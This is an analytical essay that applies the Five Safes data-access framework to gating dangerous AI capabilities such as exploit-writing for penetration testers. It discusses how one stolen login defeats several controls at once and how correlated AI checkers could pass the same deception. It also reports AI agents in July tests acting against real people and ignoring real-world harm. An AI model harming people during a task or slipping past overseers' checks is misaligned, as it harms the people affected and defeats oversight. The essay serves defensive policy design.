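Culnane and colleagues took the idea that the five controls are independent from a 2017 guide by the Australian Bureau of Statistics. The Bureau's later *Five Safes framework* (2021) presents the five as a way to balance disclosure risk against the usefulness of the data. The critics may therefore have described a common way of using the framework better than what its designers intended. Their criticism still matters, because most custodians probably learn the framework from guides like the Bureau's.

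The main defence is that the Five Safes organises decisions rather than measuring risk. Green and Ritchie call it "an empty structure, by design". They argue that the five controls have no common unit, so nobody can say how much training equals a given amount of computer security. Different arrangements also carry different kinds of risk, not just different amounts. People also change their behaviour in response to the controls, which makes any estimate unreliable.

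*On a disclosure probability statement for the 5 safes framework* (Tam, 2021) attempts to calculate an upper limit on the chance of disclosure when all five controls are in place. It starts with the control that gives the lowest chance of disclosure and multiplies that chance by a risk ratio for each of the other four. If the best control left a 1% chance and each of the others halved it, the upper limit would be about 0.06%. Green and Ritchie object that this assumes the controls are independent, but Tam proposes merging those that aren't, which is sensible. For example, a custodian that relies on one password for both "people" and "settings" should count it as one control.

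*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) describes the framework as a theory that divides disclosure risk into five parts, with loose guidelines for managing them. Such a theory could be wrong about how the parts combine. If the framework is instead an empty structure, it can't be wrong, but using it doesn't show that a plan is good. Green and Ritchie blame bad plans on their implementation, but a custodian gets little warning of a bad plan if it fits the framework as easily as a good one.

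The criticisms about dependence, changing risk and the word "safe" therefore still hold. The claim that the framework discourages defence in depth (several layers of protection) is weaker, because Ritchie wanted overlapping controls at ONS from the start. Culnane and colleagues also want custodians to prefer strong technical methods such as differential privacy, but AI developers have no equivalent method for dangerous capabilities.

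### The arithmetic of shared failure

Imagine five controls that each fail one time in ten. How often they fail to prevent harm depends on how they are connected:

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm requires all five to fail, and they fail independently | 0.1⁵ | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, but a stolen account defeats all five one time in 100 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ | About 1 in 100 |
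| The stolen account defeats four, and the fifth still works nine times in ten | 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Any single failure is enough | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |

In the last row, the failure of one control brings down the others. Few real systems are that fragile or as strong as the first row. A shared cause of failure that seems rare makes the system about 1,000 times less safe than it would be if the controls failed independently.

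A weakness shared by all five controls also changes what a custodian should improve. Halving the failure rate of every control would leave the chance of harm in the second row at about one in 100, while halving the number of stolen accounts would halve it. Adding a sixth control that the stolen account also defeats would barely reduce the risk, but making one existing control immune to the theft would cut it to a tenth.

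In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make the same argument about methods for making AI systems behave safely. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, all ten would fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in one in ten if they always failed together. They compared seven methods and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. They recommend prioritizing methods that fail in different circumstances from the rest, even if those methods fail more often. For a custodian, a mediocre check that doesn't depend on the user's login may therefore be more useful than an excellent one that does.

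Nobody has measured how often a single cause defeats several access controls. A custodian that tests each control separately might find that each fails 10% of the time, but it would not detect a shared cause. To detect one, it would have to stage a complete breach, for example by giving a tester a real user's login and seeing how far the tester gets.

### Where shared causes come from

The borrowed accounts at UK Biobank defeated the controls on people and projects together, because the borrowers got access under the account holder's vetting and approved purpose. Both controls can also fail together at the approval stage if they rely on the same application form for evidence, since an applicant who lies convincingly on it can pass both checks.

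Custodians sometimes rely on one type of control to excuse a known fault in another. When researchers showed that sophisticated attacks could extract private data through DataSHIELD, the remote analysis system, DataSHIELD's *Statement* responded that such attacks don't materially change protection where access governance is strong. That is reasonable for strangers, whom good governance keeps out, but much less reassuring for an approved user who turns dishonest, because governance has already failed by then and only the technical protection remains.

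More than one control on Anthropic's restricted Mythos model failed at once on the day the company announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the login of the member who worked for the contractor, and that Anthropic had seen no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems.

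The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. The group got past the vetting, the approval of purposes and the restricted setting with one contractor's login and a good guess. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 or so admitted companies probably had access.

A shared supplier can expose several developers at once. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three companies involved one outside testing firm. Even if each company applies the five controls carefully, they may offer little protection when all three trust the same supplier's systems.

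The model can also be a shared cause of failure. The agents that acted against real people in AISI's July tests worked for trusted staff on an approved project, so checks on people and purposes had no problem to detect. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic regarded Mythos 5's behaviour in those tests as severe.

Using AI to check AI may also make the controls more likely to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software written and tested by models, cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. If a developer used related models to screen applicants, block answers and review alarms, the same deception might get past all three. A human reviewer, or a checker from an unrelated model family, would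 be more independent.

### A penetration tester applies

A penetration tester attacks a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A hypothetical firm with 12 testers has a three-week contract to test a bank's payment system and wants a model that will write working exploits.

The project is legitimate if the bank has agreed to it. A custodian would want the name of the system, the dates and the bank's written authorisation. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm such authorisation. It doesn't list this requirement for testing firms, which always test systems belonging to others, although the programme's terms may cover it. OpenAI considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The second criterion might favour large or well-known firms.

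For people, the firm would rely on its testers' certificates and background checks. For settings, Anthropic requires the firm to attest that it uses company-controlled devices, limits outgoing network connections and has a login method that resists phishing (tricking people into revealing their login details). These measures address the stolen account directly and probably help more than another certificate would, although Anthropic relies on the firm's word that they are in place.

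The controls on data and outputs are much weaker, because the tester needs the model's full ability to write exploits, and the exploit is the output. The custodian must therefore compensate with strong controls on projects, people and settings, but a stolen login can defeat all three at once. The original ONS laboratory also accepted unsafe data, but its staff checked every result before release.

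The firm could use a public service, a vetted tier or an isolated workspace. The last column of this table is an analogy with a trusted research environment, since no developer appears to offer one for this work:

| | Public service | Vetted tier | Isolated workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | General rules on use | Approval of a type of work | Written authorisation for each test |
| People | An account | Checks on the firm, which vouches for its testers | The same, with each session tied to one tester |
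| Settings | The tester's own computer | The firm's devices and network | A sealed system holding a copy of the target |
| Data (capabilities) | Strongest models withheld | Strongest models available | Strongest models available |
| Outputs | Most cyber work blocked | Fewer blocks, with logs and reviews of alarms | Staff review whatever leaves |
| Main cost | Blocked work and false alarms | Paperwork, a wait of weeks, and less privacy | Reviewers' time, and building the copy |
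| What remains uncontrolled | Harmless-looking requests that add up, and a switch to an open-weight model | A stolen account, a dishonest tester, and the exploit once written | Photographs, memory, and differences between the copy and the real system |

The public service would frustrate the firm. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's safeguards stopped an answer from Opus 5.5 and a weaker model took over. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can react to text the user never wrote. A tester who reads malicious code all day would probably trigger them constantly. Some testers would then switch to an open-weight model, whose developer cannot see what they do.

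The vetted tier suits the work much better. OpenAI has likewise reserved penetration testing for its least restricted access. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes that access as open only to "trusted customer partners". OpenAI also lets approved users turn on reduced refusals for individual requests, so ordinary work keeps the standard safeguards. This prevents some accidents, but someone who steals an approved user's account can turn on reduced refusals too.

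Anthropic retains requests and answers by default to look for misuse, and normally requires that people can review automatic alarms. Some organisations are exempt from retention for their internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Either arrangement may make it harder for Anthropic to notice a thief who behaves like a tester.

Only the workspace has a check that someone with a stolen login can't control. Its reviewer could phone the bank, using a number from the original contract, and ask whether it expects this exploit. If the reviewer caught nine thefts in ten, the chance of harm would fall from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, as in the third row of the arithmetic. A developer could add the same phone call to a vetted tier, for the first exploit of each new job. This would cost far less than building a copy of a payment system,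 but the developer would have to withhold the exploit until the bank answered.

Some weaknesses should rule out access however strong the other controls are. Green and Ritchie describe work by Boniface and colleagues on such "red lines", one of which is that data should not be available without an ethical basis for access. For penetration testing, the equivalent requirement is the system owner's consent. If the bank hasn't agreed to the test, better vetting and a more secure workspace don't make it acceptable.

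### What the five questions leave out

A custodian could answer all five questions well for this firm and still not know what to do if one of the firm's exploits was used in a robbery. The questions help the custodian decide on access, but they don't require a plan for what happens afterwards. Someone has to receive the alarm, suspend the account, preserve the logs and warn the bank.

The custodian also needs rules for withdrawing access. Ritchie and Green compare accreditation to a driving licence, which the authorities can take away from a bad driver. The threat of losing access deters misuse, but Culnane and colleagues point out that a ban doesn't undo harm a user has already caused. A ban can also cause harm. If Anthropic closed the firm's account during a test, the bank might be left with flaws that the firm had found but not yet explained. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw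 access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm that exceeds its user limit also loses the programme in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

The American government's June order showed how indiscriminate a withdrawal can be. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that security experts who opposed the order called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, attackers could use other tools, while defenders lost one that had just found weaknesses in the government's own classified systems. A withdrawal plan could have separated suspicious accounts from the rest and given defenders time to switch tools.

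The five questions don't require an independent audit either. A developer can record that a firm's devices are secure based only on the firm's own statement. UK Biobank's experience with deletion forms suggests that such statements are weak evidence.

The largest gap may be the custodian's incentives, which differ between data and AI. Ritchie and Green argue that public bodies have strong reasons to be too cautious with data, since officials are blamed for leaks but get little credit for good research. They therefore recommend a "default-open" attitude, in which the custodian intends to share unless there are problems it can't overcome. This is useful for an overcautious statistical office but would suit AI companies less well, since they already gain customers from looser access. Culnane and colleagues suspect that even governments use the framework to favour their own interest in releasing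 data over citizens' interests.

### More safes or more duties

Several groups have tried to fill such gaps with extra categories. Besides "safe lifecycle" and "safe response", the Australian Computer Society has proposed "safe organisations", "safe outcomes" and "safe use". Others have suggested "safe law", for compliance with the law, and "safe return", for sending results back to a hospital so it can identify and treat a patient.

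Green and Ritchie's objection about blurred distinctions applies most to projects, outputs, outcomes and use. All four concern what happens with the results, so staff could argue about which heading a problem belongs under instead of dealing with it. Green and Ritchie also think most of the additions concern how well a custodian carries out its plans, which no heading can guarantee. But they concede that a separate "safe response" might force organisations to confront the issue.

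Adding duties seems better than adding headings. UK Biobank had an entry under all five headings and still let files leave unchecked, and a sixth would have given it one more box to fill. A duty says who must do what, and by when, so an outsider can check whether it happened:

| Gap | Proposed category | Duty that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Safe response | Name a person who can stop access at any hour, and rehearse a stop twice a year |
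| Changing risk | Safe lifecycle | Review approvals every six months, and whenever a comparable open-weight model appears |
| Withdrawal | None | Publish the grounds, give reasons, and let someone outside the company hear appeals |
| Independent audit | Safe organisations, in part | Have an outside auditor inspect a random sample of approved firms each year |
| The custodian's incentives | None | Keep sales staff out of approvals, and publish the numbers of refusals and withdrawals |

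Duties also have drawbacks. Outside audits might deter small testing firms, which already struggle to prove their credentials, so the developer should pay for the audits. A company can also turn a duty into a formality, for instance by rehearsing a stop at a quiet time after warning everyone. Letting an auditor choose the date of the rehearsal could prevent that.

Custodians can add these duties and still keep the five questions. The Australian government kept five principles in its law and issued separate guidance on what to do before and after applying them. An AI developer could do the same, but it could easily drop its own guidance when a large customer is waiting. The duties on audit and appeals in particular need to be set out in a contract or law.
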